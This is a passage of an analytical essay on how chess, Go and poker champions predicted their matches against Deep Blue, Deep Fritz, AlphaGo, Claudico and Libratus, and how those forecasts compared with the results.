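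There was also good evidence in these years that a player who understood computers could hold them off. Bronstein lost to Hitech, another machine from Carnegie Mellon, at the Aegon tournament in The Hague in 1990. He worked out how to avoid another such loss and, in his late sixties, scored 11½ points out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 events. His method was to give up a pawn, let the program make over-optimistic moves, and attack its king. This was anti-computer play, which means choosing positions or tactics that exploit a program's weaknesses instead of playing one's usual game. It did not always work. Zsuzsa Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, lost to a program called MChess Pro in 1995 by following the common advice to exchange pieces and wait for the computer to go wrong in the endgame.

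The success of players like Bronstein made Kasparov's 1988 offer of advice look less boastful. But each weakness a grandmaster exploited in public gave programmers something to correct.

### Before and after the 1996 match

By 1995, when IBM announced Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue, his claim had become narrower. Hopkins (1995), in *Computer Challenges World's Chess Champion*, writes that Kasparov had always insisted that no computer would ever beat him, but also that he had lost some games to computers at five or 25 minutes a side. Read literally, his claim "never shall I be beaten by a machine" was therefore already false. He now maintained that he could beat any machine in games of standard length, with two hours for the first 40 moves. This is Hopkins's paraphrase, so the wording may not be Kasparov's.

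The restriction to standard games was sensible, because people make many more tactical slips when they have to hurry, while machines make few at any speed. Kasparov could also study the games Deep Blue had played in public against grandmasters. He told Hopkins that he could draw opponents into traps once he knew their habits.

The match began in Philadelphia on 10 February 1996, and Kasparov lost the first game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chess Master Beats Computer* quotes him as saying after the fourth game, a draw, "I'm exhausted - I'm dead."

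Kasparov described the first game the following month in a *Time* magazine article, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He wrote that Deep Blue had given up a pawn to break up his position, as he might have done himself. He had believed that a computer would never play such a move, because it couldn't judge the long-term value of the damage. He learned afterward that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later.

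Kasparov found this reassuring. If the machine had only calculated, he could keep exploiting the usual weaknesses of such machines, and he did so for five games. In one, he slightly changed the order of a well-known series of opening moves, so Deep Blue could not use its stored games and played without a plan. In general, he tried to avoid giving it a definite goal to calculate towards, such as winning a piece or attacking the king. He concluded that its intelligence was of an inefficient and inflexible kind "that makes me think I have a few years left".

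This was a large retreat from his "never" of 1989, but it was still too optimistic, as he lost the rematch about fourteen months after the essay appeared. His reasoning explains part of the error. He learned from the way Deep Blue found the pawn sacrifice what kinds of position it would play badly that February. But the sacrifice also showed that a deep enough search could produce moves he had thought required judgement, and there was no reason to expect the search depth to stay the same.

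IBM's team saw the same score differently. Three weeks after the match, they thought they had given Kasparov a respectable and perhaps an equal challenge, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. On the result alone, Kasparov's reading was better, since he had taken four points from the last five games.

### What Kasparov said and knew before May 1997

The record of Kasparov's confidence before the rematch is thin, and much of it comes from other people or from Kasparov years later. *A Letter from Gary Kasparov* (1997), a column from June of that year, called it obvious from his comments before the match that he had not expected to lose, but the columnist already knew the result. In a 2003 film quoted by CBS News, Kasparov recalled thinking, "I will beat the machine, whatever happens. Look at Game One." Game One was already over, so he was recalling his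 mood during the match, not before it. In a 2019 interview reported by ChessBase (2019), he was asked whether he had gone into the match believing that humans were still supreme, and he said, "Yes. Most likely."

All three suggest that Kasparov expected to win, and he probably did. None includes a score or probability that he gave before the first game, so they don't show whether he expected to win narrowly or easily. Lee Sedol, by contrast, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo "5–0 or 4–1".

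Kasparov had good reason to be confident. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) notes that he had never lost a match. He had beaten Deep Blue the year before and had improved since. Schaeffer and Plaat report that his rating had reached a record 2820 and that he had just scored 8½ out of 11 at Linares, one of the strongest tournaments in the world, beating everyone who finished second to sixth. Most experts expected him to take at least four of the six points.

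IBM had announced that the new Deep Blue was twice as fast, but the extra speed alone was not alarming. If another ply of search takes six times the speed and adds about 200 rating points, as it did for programs of the 1970s, then doubling the speed adds a little under 80 points, less than the 120-point lead implied by a 4–2 score.

Kasparov could not see how much Joel Benjamin's work since August 1996 had improved the program. Benjamin had a long record of beating computers, including six wins out of six at the 1993 Harvard Cup, so he knew from experience where they went wrong. Several other grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas of Spain, also tested the machine. Details of these preparations began to come out only after the match. The team had put most of its effort into positions that computers had a reputation for playing badly, which were the positions Kasparov planned to aim for.

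Practice games would have revealed this, but Kasparov had none to study. The only recent public games were played by Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version that toured the country giving exhibitions. Before the 1996 match he could study the machine's games against grandmasters, but before the 1997 match the full version had not played in public since he last faced it. After losing, he asked for a rematch in which he would receive the records of ten Deep Blue games beforehand.

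But Kasparov knew before the match that he had not seen those games, and he accepted the conditions anyway. This is some evidence that he did not think the machine might have changed completely, since that possibility would have given him good reason to insist on the games before signing. Schaeffer and Plaat, who watched the match in New York, concluded that he had refused to believe Deep Blue could play much better than the programs sold in shops.

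### New York, May 1997

The first game, on 3 May, went as Kasparov had expected. He kept the position quiet, gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a kind of exchange computers were notoriously bad at judging, and won in 45 moves without moving any piece beyond his own half of the board. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he wrote that conventional anti-computer strategy had worked perfectly in this game but never again. After the game, nearly everyone seemed to be predicting a rout.

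Kasparov used the same strategy in the second game, aiming for a closed position with the black pieces. This time Deep Blue outplayed him. At one point it could have won material by moving its queen, but that would have given Kasparov active play. The program searched for about 15 minutes, rather than its usual three, and moved a bishop to e4, which kept its advantage and denied him that play. Kasparov had called computers "notoriously materialistic" in a 1996 essay, and he found the bishop move so hard to explain that he hinted at human help. He resigned on move 45, and analysts soon found that he could have forced a draw.

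Three draws followed. Kasparov had the better chances in all of them and missed at least one win in the fourth game. On 11 May he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 2½–3½. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes him explaining later that he had known the move allowed a strong piece sacrifice, but had not expected a machine to play it without seeing a concrete gain. IBM's team had already stored the sacrifice in Deep Blue's opening book.

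Kasparov believed that he was the stronger player and that the new Deep Blue would have the usual weaknesses of a computer. The result settles little about who was stronger. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played the better chess but failed to take his chances, whereas Regan rated Deep Blue's moves higher, with a wide margin of error. The second game was strong evidence against his belief about the computer's weaknesses, and it would have been just as strong if he had found the draw or gone on to win the match. After his defeat he said, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, that the computer was "far stronger than anybody expected".

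In his essay for *Time* that month, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was not invincible and that he could have won with proper preparation. He challenged IBM to a ten-game match that autumn, with all the prize money going to the winner. IBM declined and retired Deep Blue. Both this offer and the one Levy made to Hans Berliner sound like confident bets, but nobody accepted either.

Kasparov's next match against a computer was in 2003, when he drew with Deep Junior. He was much more cautious beforehand. ChessBase's *Questions, questions* summarizes a newspaper interview in which he said, "Hopefully I will play better." He said that Deep Blue's chess knowledge had been quite primitive, and that the new programs had accumulated an immense amount.

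### Kramnik and Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik knew his opponent better than Kasparov had known Deep Blue. In a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he described preparing for a match originally planned for 2001 by going through Kasparov's 1997 games against Deep Blue with Fritz running on his laptop. To his great surprise, Fritz seemed to play better than Deep Blue, and it usually chose slightly better moves in positions that required positional judgement. He was "even a bit frightened", because Fritz would run on a faster computer in the match.

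These memories date from about sixteen years later, but an undated remark in ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov Begs to Differ* agrees with them. Kramnik said there that Fritz was "clearly stronger than Deep Blue, whatever the hardware". Kasparov objected that Deep Blue had come close to perfection in some of the games. Each had an interest in the question, since a stronger Fritz would make a win by Kramnik more impressive, while a stronger Deep Blue would make Kasparov's loss easier to excuse.

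Kramnik does not forecast the score of the 2002 or 2006 match in either his remark or his foreword. He was not dismissing his opponent, though, since he said it was better than the machine that beat Kasparov. In 2002 he won two and drew two of the first four games. He then blundered a piece in the fifth, lost the sixth after an unwise sacrifice, and drew the match. He lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. In the foreword he admits that he was less careful about other people's matches. He did not take computers very seriously in the 1990s and was sure that Kasparov would win both times.

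### Which forecasts failed first

| Date | Forecast | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1988 | Kasparov: no computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | Date | Wrong after ten months |
| 1989 | Kasparov: no machine will ever beat him | "Never" | Wrong by 1995 in fast games, in 1996 in a standard game and in 1997 in a match |
| October 1989 | Kasparov: machines can beat strong grandmasters in two or three years | Date | About right |
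| February 1990 | Karpov: he should beat Deep Thought | Match | Right |
| 1993 | Larsen: perhaps twenty years until a machine beats Kasparov | Date | Wrong after four years |
| 1995 | Kasparov: he can beat any machine at standard length | Match, though stated generally | Right in 1996, wrong in 1997 |
| March 1996 | Kasparov: he has "a few years left" | Date | Wrong after about fourteen months |
| May 1997 | Kasparov: he will win, going by later accounts | Match | Wrong |

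The champions predicted their own matches correctly until 1997, but they misjudged how long their lead over machines would last. The first forecast of a date for the end of that lead had failed more than eight years earlier. To predict the next match, a player mainly needs to know how strong the machine is now, and Karpov and Kasparov could judge that from its games. Predicting a date also requires knowing how fast the machine is improving, which is harder to judge from the board.

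By 1997 this distinction no longer held. The full Deep Blue had not been seen for fifteen months, so even a match forecast depended on estimating how much it had improved. Kasparov and Larsen had been getting that kind of estimate wrong since 1988, and all three of the failed date forecasts had put the machines' success too late.

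## Statements in the weeks before a match: Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Like Kasparov in 1997, Lee Sedol had to forecast a match against a program that its makers had changed since outsiders last saw it play. Lee said much more beforehand than Kasparov did, and news reports from the time record his forecasts from January 2016 to the day before the first game.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points for moving second, which were set at 7.5 in Lee's match. Professionals hold ranks from 1 dan to 9 dan, and amateurs have a separate dan scale below that. Lee was a 9 dan who had turned professional at 12 and won 18 international titles.

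The search methods that worked in chess had failed in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a typical game lasts 150 moves, compared with 80 (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The best earlier programs had reached only the level of strong amateurs.

### The games against Fan Hui

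In October 2015 AlphaGo's developer, Google's London company DeepMind, invited Fan Hui to play the program in private. Fan was a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships. "Before I played with AlphaGo, I thought I would win," he said the following January, in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. MIT Technology Review quotes his reason as "it is just a program." He later recalled on Google Arts & Culture that he had found it unthinkable that a program could beat a professional.

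DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, so Fan made no public forecast and all of these statements date from after his defeat. They are still believable, because Fan had nothing to gain from admitting that he had misjudged the program, and the referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, had also expected him to win.

Fan and AlphaGo played ten games in five days. In the mornings each side had an hour, followed by countdown periods of 30 seconds a move, and AlphaGo won all five games. In the afternoons they played with the 30-second countdown from the start, and AlphaGo won 3–2. Manning reports in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that Fan thought he would do better with more time. He did better in the faster games, though ten games are too few to settle the question.

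The games Lee could study were the five morning games, which DeepMind had published. They did not look like the play of a program about to beat the best players in the world. Fan lost the first, a quiet game, by 2½ points, and Manning thought he had relaxed too early. In the second, Fan failed to punish AlphaGo's mistake on move 45. In the third, AlphaGo gave away a large corner and played a move that Manning called "particularly crass". Fan could have made the game safe with a simple reply, but he overreached, lost, and was so upset that he went out for a walk.

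A 9-dan professional reading these game records would have seen AlphaGo make errors that he could expect to exploit and that its weaker opponent repeatedly failed to punish. But wins against a weaker player set only a minimum for the winner's strength. AlphaGo's eight wins from ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 rating points over Fan, while five wins from five would fit any lead, however large.

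AlphaGo's training also made its moves misleading. Silver and colleagues scored each practice game +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, so a program trained this way may choose safe moves that look slack when it is ahead. Manning noticed that AlphaGo was not very aggressive when it wasn't behind. A stronger opponent might therefore have drawn stronger play from the same version.

### From acceptance to "5–0 or 4–1"

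Lee took less than five minutes to accept DeepMind's challenge, according to The Verge's *Google vs. Go*. He said the invitation had surprised him because he hadn't expected a program to reach the level of top players for another decade or so.

Lee's quick acceptance is weaker evidence of confidence than Levy's bets. The winner's prize was $1 million, which DeepMind would give to charity if AlphaGo won. Lee also received $150,000 for taking part and $20,000 for each game he won. He risked his reputation but none of his own money, and the match would have been worth playing even if he had thought he would probably lose.

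In his first public statement, on 27 January, Lee said he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but that he was confident he could win "at least this time". The British Go Association printed the statement in *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), alongside the news of Fan's defeat.

In mid-February, Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo was about two stones weaker than he was. In Go, a weaker player can be given free stones at the start to even up the game. At a press conference in Seoul on 22 February, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to the Associated Press report *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016), his reasons were that the October games showed the program was still slightly below his level and that it had not had enough time to improve. He added that in a year or two it would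 be "really hard to guess the results".

These statements imply different gaps in strength. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank, or roughly one handicap stone, with 230 rating points. A player with a 230-point lead would win a five-game match 5–0 or 4–1 about 72% of the time, and a two-stone lead would make those scores even more likely. If "slightly" meant 50 points, the figure would be only about 29%. The word comes from a reporter's paraphrase of a translation, so it may not deserve much weight. But Lee may also have felt that even a small advantage in skill would decide nearly every game, which is not true under the rating formula.

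### Five months of unseen training

Lee's second reason, that AlphaGo had not had time to improve, was the weaker of the two. Five months is a short time for a top professional to improve, but the published account of AlphaGo's training showed that it could practise much faster than a human.

DeepMind had built the October version in stages. It first trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict strong players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the expert's move correctly 57% of the time. DeepMind then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. With neither side searching ahead, the adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves, a gain of at least 240 rating points.

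DeepMind trained a second network to estimate who was winning, using another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself. When playing an opponent, AlphaGo used the first network to pick out a few promising moves and the second to evaluate the resulting positions, so it could search far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

By the end of January, the paper's readers could learn that DeepMind had produced tens of millions of practice games and that practice against itself had made the network much stronger. They couldn't tell from this how strong the March version would be against people, and further practice might have helped less. But given both facts, "not enough time" was a poor reason to assume that the program would stay near its October level.

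In mid-February, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said of AlphaGo at a conference in Washington, "It's improving right now when I'm talking to you," according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. He said that people who doubted AlphaGo's chances perhaps didn't realize how much it had improved. A developer has reasons to promote a coming match, and Hassabis gave no measurement that an outsider could check.

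On 22 February, Google DeepMind (2016) published Lee's own forecast in a press release, alongside comments from other professionals. One of them, Korean team head coach Yoo Changhyuk, expected Lee to win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but he also warned that nobody knew how much it had improved since.

DeepMind didn't fully know how strong AlphaGo was either. A contributor to AlphaGo told the University of Toronto that the games against Fan had shown the team its strength in October. Before the Seoul match, the team had no comparable test against a player like Lee. Fan kept playing AlphaGo in the months between and saw it improve, but he was too weak to show how it would do against one of the best players in the world.

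### The day before the first game

On 8 March Hassabis gave a presentation in Seoul on how AlphaGo worked, and Lee told the press that it had changed his mind. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that the program "may have acquired human intuition to some extent" and that he needed to be a little more nervous. He now thought the result would probably not be 5–0, but he was still confident of winning because it still seemed hard for a machine to match human intuition. According to The Korea Times, he told reporters that he had never thought about losing the first game.

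Go players use "intuition" to mean the ability to see at once which few moves deserve attention and who is ahead, in positions too complicated to calculate. AlphaGo's two networks did these two jobs. Lee said he didn't fully understand the system, but he had grasped the main point, that the computer was considering millions of possible moves and narrowing them down, while a person might calculate 1,000. DeepMind had published this design six weeks earlier. Lee had apparently predicted 5–0 or 4–1 without knowing how the program chose its moves.

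Lee's revision was smaller than it sounded. A player needs a lead of about 330 rating points to have a better than even chance of winning 5–0, so Lee could have stopped predicting that score while still thinking himself far stronger than AlphaGo.

How much more Lee Sedol conceded depends on the translation. Youkyung Lee (2016), in *Go master*, took him to mean that a human mistake could cost him the match. Yoon, in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*, quotes him as saying only that he might lose a game that way. Only the first version would be a real loss of confidence, since he had already allowed for a 4–1 win in February.

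In either version, Lee expected to win if he played without mistakes. He did not allow for the possibility that AlphaGo had become the stronger player.

Lee Sedol's preparation fits this view. He spent one or two hours a day imagining the games, mainly to get used to playing without reading an opponent's mood. The week before the match, he won three games in a team tournament in China before losing to Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. He accepted Chinese scoring, which differs slightly from his usual Korean rules, and had no games by the current version of AlphaGo. Hassabis told Hojoon Lee of the Korean newspaper ETNews that DeepMind had done no special training for the match and had used only data from the program's own practice.

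### Seoul, March 2016

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March, when Lee resigned after 186 moves. "Actually, I never imagined that I would lose," he said, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Defeats Lee Sedol in First Game of Historic "Man vs Machine"* (2016). Cho Hanseung, another 9-dan, thought the program was much stronger than it had been against Fan.

Lee then sharply revised his forecast. PBS reported that he now put his chance of winning the match at 50–50. He had lost the first game and had to win at least three of the remaining four, so an even chance of winning the match meant a 61% chance in each game. That would still put him about 80 rating points ahead of AlphaGo. If he meant instead that each remaining game was 50–50, his chance of winning the match was 31%.

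The score alone did not require such a large revision. Even with the 136-point lead implied by his February forecast, Lee would have had a 31% chance of losing any one game. He had learned more from AlphaGo's moves than from the result, because a day of play against the current version showed him things he could not have learned from the October records.

Lee Sedol lost the second game on 10 March, and this time he could not blame a mistake for throwing away a good position. "From the beginning there was no moment I thought I was leading," he said, as quoted in Youkyung Lee's *Human Go champion 'speechless' after 2nd loss to machine* (2016). About the next game, he said only that it would not be easy.

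Commentators thought that Lee had been trying anti-computer play. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running record of the match, Yoo says that Lee made difficult moves in the first game to disrupt the program's play and, when that failed, played safely in the second. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan, thought that Lee returned to his own style only in the third game. Lee lost that game too, after 176 moves, and so lost the match.

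Lee and AlphaGo played the last two games anyway. In the fourth, Lee was behind until he played a brilliant move, move 78. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reports that by then Lee had admitted underestimating the program, though he also said it was not perfect. Hassabis had explained before the match that AlphaGo would not learn during it, since a handful of games contain too little data. Lee therefore faced the same opponent throughout and could use what he learned in one game in the next.

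Lee asked to take Black in the fifth game because he had won with White and thought a win with Black would be more valuable. Hassabis agreed. The game was close until near the end, but Lee resigned after 280 moves and lost the match 4–1.

A loss by that score was strong evidence that Lee had overestimated his lead, but it is less clear which of his two reasons misled him. He may have judged the October version correctly and underestimated only how much it would improve over the next five months, or he may have underrated it from the start. No player of his strength is known to have tested that version, so the Seoul games don't show which error he made. Cho's remark suggests that Lee was at least partly wrong about the five months.

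The day before the match, Lee said that machines would eventually defeat human players. He never claimed, as Kasparov had in 1989, that they would always fall short. He misjudged the timing, but his error was small compared with those of the chess champions. He expected the result of such a match to become impossible to guess in 2017 or 2018, but it already was when he played AlphaGo.

### Ke Jie, who saw Lee lose

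Ke Jie, an 18-year-old Chinese 9-dan, was a possible next opponent for AlphaGo. In remarks that DeepMind reprinted in its February press release, he said he used to think a machine could never beat a human, or at least not within ten years. He called AlphaGo's result against Fan unbelievable but thought Lee would win in March.

Ke changed his mind after Lee's first loss. Shine's *AlphaGo can't beat me, says Chinese Go grandmaster Ke Jie* reports that on 10 March he admitted he had underestimated the program and had expected Lee to win 5–0. He now rated his own chances against it at 60%. He also said AlphaGo would beat all human players, perhaps in a few years or "even a few months later".

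Ke's 60% is one of the few numerical probabilities champions gave, and it was reasonable given the results available a week later. Ke had won eight of his ten games against Lee, and AlphaGo went on to win four of its five. Both had won 80% of their games against the same opponent, which suggests that a match between them would be about even. Ke's estimate implies that he was about 70 Elo points stronger, and there were far too few games to rule out a difference that small.

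The comparison held only for the AlphaGo of March 2016, as Ke knew. After the match he still believed he could win, because machines had "loopholes in certain calculations", but China Daily's *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup* (2016) reports that he expected his chances to shrink as the program taught itself. That would have been a reason to play at once, yet Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) says that he at first declined a match, while writing on social media, "It may defeat Lee Sedol, but not me." They did not play for another fourteen months.

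Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo, playing anonymously online as Master, beat one leading professional after another. Fortune (2017) gives its record as 60–0, including three wins against Ke. Ke's forecast of the date, made the previous March, had come true in about ten months. It was much better than any chess champion's forecast of when machines would overtake them, perhaps because he made it the day after watching a machine beat a player nearly as strong as he was.

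Ke now became modest about his own chances too. He said he didn't think he could win easily, which was still optimistic given that professionals had lost sixty games in a row. In April he agreed to a three-game match in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, with $1.5 million for him if he won. On the eve of the first game he published a letter, which Quartz translated in full. In it he wrote that the future belonged to AI and that these would be his last games against it. He promised to fight with all his passion and said he would not care about the result, but he did not predict the score.

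Ke made his forecast with much better information than Lee had, because he had already lost to Master, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind brought to Wuzhen. He was also writing after a public humiliation of his whole profession, when boasting would have looked foolish, so his modesty may partly reflect what he was willing to say rather than what he believed.

Ke lost all three games between 23 and 27 May, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and the other two by resignation. The half-point is poor evidence that he came close, since AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin. Fortune (2017) reported Ke as saying that the program had played much like a human the year before, but now played "like the God of Go".

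## What the poker professionals expected of Libratus

Four poker professionals began playing Libratus, a program built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, on 11 January 2017. Ke Jie had lost to Master three times before he played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, but the poker professionals had no such warning because Libratus had never played in public. Jason Les and Dong Kim had been on the team that beat an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, in 2015. The other two, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, were new to the contest.

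### Why a poker match takes so many hands

Both matches used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Five shared cards then appear on the table, first three together and then two more one at a time, with another round of betting after each step. A player who folds gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. "No-limit" means that players can bet all the chips they have in front of them. In Pittsburgh, each player started every hand with 20,000 chips. The larger of the two forced opening bets, the big blind, was 100 chips, and players measure their win rates in big blinds per 100 hands.

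A single hand can therefore cost 200 big blinds, while a good player's advantage over another may be only a tenth of a big blind per hand. The margin and significance level published for the Libratus match imply that results varied from hand to hand with a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds. Over n hands, the typical effect of luck on the win rate is then

100 × 14/√n big blinds per 100 hands

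which comes to about 11 for 15,000 hands, 5 for 80,000 and 4 for 120,000. Luck moves the result by more than this about one time in three.

Professionals often judge each other on much less play. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) mentions a challenge match in which Kim beat another specialist by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands over 15,000 hands. That margin is only slightly larger than the typical effect of luck, so a poker professional has weaker evidence of his own strength than a chess master with a long-established rating.

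The organizers of both matches reduced the effect of luck by dealing every hand twice. If one player held aces against the computer's kings, a teammate in another room held the kings against the computer's aces. Suppose the first player won 5,000 chips with the aces and the teammate lost 10,000 with the kings. The first result alone looks like a success for the humans, but they lost 5,000 chips overall, which suggests that the computer played better. The estimate of 14 big blinds already reflects this reduction in luck.

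### The match against Claudico

Les, Kim, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk played Claudico at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Polk ranked himself first in the world at this form of poker, and several other players agreed. Each of the four played 20,000 hands, and together they finished 732,713 chips ahead, a win rate of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. According to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), Li won 529,033 chips, nearly three-quarters of the total, Polk won 213,671, Kim won 70,491 and Les lost 80,482.

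Carnegie Mellon called the result a "statistical tie", but it was evidence that the humans were better. Their lead was significant at the 90% level, though not at the 95% level that researchers usually require. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced a margin this large between one time in 20 and one time in ten. Someone who began with no idea which side was better, or by how much, should have ended at least 95% sure that the humans were better.

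Sandholm also argued that the lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million in play money bet during the match (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Such a small percentage doesn't show whether the lead was luck, since a casino also keeps a small share of the money bet and still wins reliably. Polk replied, "I'd say the humans have the edge." He told the Los Angeles Times (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, 2015) that he didn't think the programmers would have called it a tie if they had been ahead. Polk had the stronger argument, though the evidence was not conclusive.

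### What the players found wrong with Claudico

The full game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a computer to work through. Claudico's programmers had it solve a simplified version that allowed only certain bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. If the bet was a fraction x of the pot, and the nearest sizes were A below and B above, the chance of rounding down to A was

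(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Ganzfried, who helped to build Claudico, gives the example of a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, which is a fifth of the pot. If the nearest choices were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Claudico would, one time in six, act as if the opponent had not bet.

After such a rounding, the program's record of the pot was wrong for the rest of the hand. In one hand, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 chips but was following a strategy meant for about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four to a pair of nines. It needed to win only about 25% of the time to justify staying in, and against the nines it would have won about 33%. Polk went through this hand and a similar one with Ganzfried after the match, and Ganzfried came away believing Polk considered this problem Claudico's biggest weakness. Such mistakes were individually rare, but opponents who knew about them could choose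 awkward bet sizes on purpose.

The professionals also disliked some of Claudico's enormous bluffs. It once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a very weak hand when three of the shared cards were spades. A good player would prefer to hold a spade when making that bluff, because the opponent is then less likely to have a flush. Claudico did not fully account for this, and its programmers removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets.

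The players left Pittsburgh with a plan that had worked, which was to find the program's mistakes and keep exploiting them. But Les, Li and Polk still expected computers to overtake them, and none of them said "never", as Kasparov had in 1989. "We know they'll eventually crush us," Les said during the match. He told the university that Claudico's progress over its predecessor in eight months had been "huge".

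### What Les said before the first hand

Spice's *Upping the Ante*, the university's announcement of the 2017 match, reports that Les called the outcome hard to predict. He assumed Libratus would be "even more challenging" than Claudico, given the resources and ideas Sandholm's team had had in the 20 months between the matches. He also thought professionals had improved, because many now studied with software based on game theory.

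Les reasoned better here than Kasparov did in 1997 or Lee Sedol did in 2016. Like them, he had never seen the current version of the program he faced, but he allowed for improvement on both sides and did not claim to know which had improved more. Being the only member of the 2015 team to lose to Claudico may have made him cautious. He also had a degree in computer science.

Les told Motherboard just before the match that there was "nothing to observe and study to prepare". In 2015 he had taken too long to stop considering how his play looked to his opponent, as he would against a person who adapts, even though the program ignored its opponents' habits. This time he planned "maximum exploitation" of any weakness the team could "(hopefully) find".

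On the first day of play, Les compared Libratus to someone who had practised in Antarctica for years and was only now starting to play others. "I don't know what to expect," he said (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). Another remark from that day sounds more confident: "It means something to me to know that a computer cannot defeat us" (Aupperlee, 2017, *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*). But in the same article he said that losing would not be a bad thing, because the research would help people.

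The university's announcement, its report on the opening day and the coverage in Motherboard and Card Player's *Top Poker Pros To Take On New Poker Bot* quote no forecast by Kim, McAulay or Chou. The common claim that the four were confident therefore has little support from before the match. It may have come from other people's opinions. Walters and Watts (2015) wrote in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* that the professionals had been confident they would "crush" Claudico. But the article was publicity for the match and quoted nobody saying so, and only Les and Kim played again in 2017. Bookmakers made Libratus a clear underdog, which shows what bettors thought.

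Polk, the best-known player from the 2015 team, was confident that the humans would win, but he was no longer playing. After watching the early hands online, he told Aupperlee that Libratus used many of Claudico's strategies and that the improvement it would need to beat the humans was "just not that likely". He was judging the new program by the old one, a mistake Les had avoided.

The players' agreement to take part is not evidence of confidence either, because they would divide a $200,000 prize fund even if all four lost to Libratus. Each would receive at least $20,000, and shares of the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better each player did than the worst performer among the four.

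### Twenty days in January

The professionals agreed to play 120,000 hands in all, 50% more than in 2015, to make another inconclusive result less likely. Each was to play 30,000 hands, and they played two at a time from eleven in the morning until the evening.

Libratus won on each of the first three days. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), an article published eleven days after the match ended, Les said of the first day's loss, "Whatever -- not a big deal." On the score alone, he was right, because at about 5,500 hands a day, luck typically moves one day's result by 19 big blinds per 100 hands. The players could also expect to do better once they had studied their unfamiliar opponent.

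The professionals narrowed the gap on the fourth day, and after the sixth they were within 50,000 chips of the lead. Les remembered the mood as "really confident" and remembered thinking, "We know how to play, we're going to be able to win." This is the clearest forecast of victory by any of the four, but it describes their mood after a week of play, and Les was speaking after he had lost.

The recovery did not justify much confidence. By then the professionals had played about 33,000 hands and were losing by about 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Luck typically shifts the result over that many hands by nearly 8 big blinds per 100, so theirs was compatible with anything from a true disadvantage of about 17 to a true advantage of about 14. The final margin fell within this range.

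By the first week, Les was already calling the match the hardest thing he had ever done, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *Inside the Ultimate Man vs. Machine Poker Match in Pittsburgh*. The four players stayed up late in their hotel rooms analyzing the day's hands together, although part of their pay depended on beating each other.

After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by 459,154 chips. In *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, Spice and Allen (2017) report that Chou said he and his colleagues had underestimated the program at first. "The first couple of days, we had high hopes," he said. They had been losing on those days, so their hopes must have been based on something other than the score, probably the weaknesses they were finding. Chou's admission is the best evidence that the players expected to do better than they did. But he made it nine days into the match,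 and it doesn't show that they had predicted a win, because they could have underestimated Libratus by expecting a close match.

At that point Libratus's lead was still inconclusive. Libratus was winning by 9.3 big blinds per 100 hands, almost exactly the rate at which the humans had beaten Claudico in 2015, but over fewer hands. Anyone who had called the 2015 match a tie should have called this one a tie so far.

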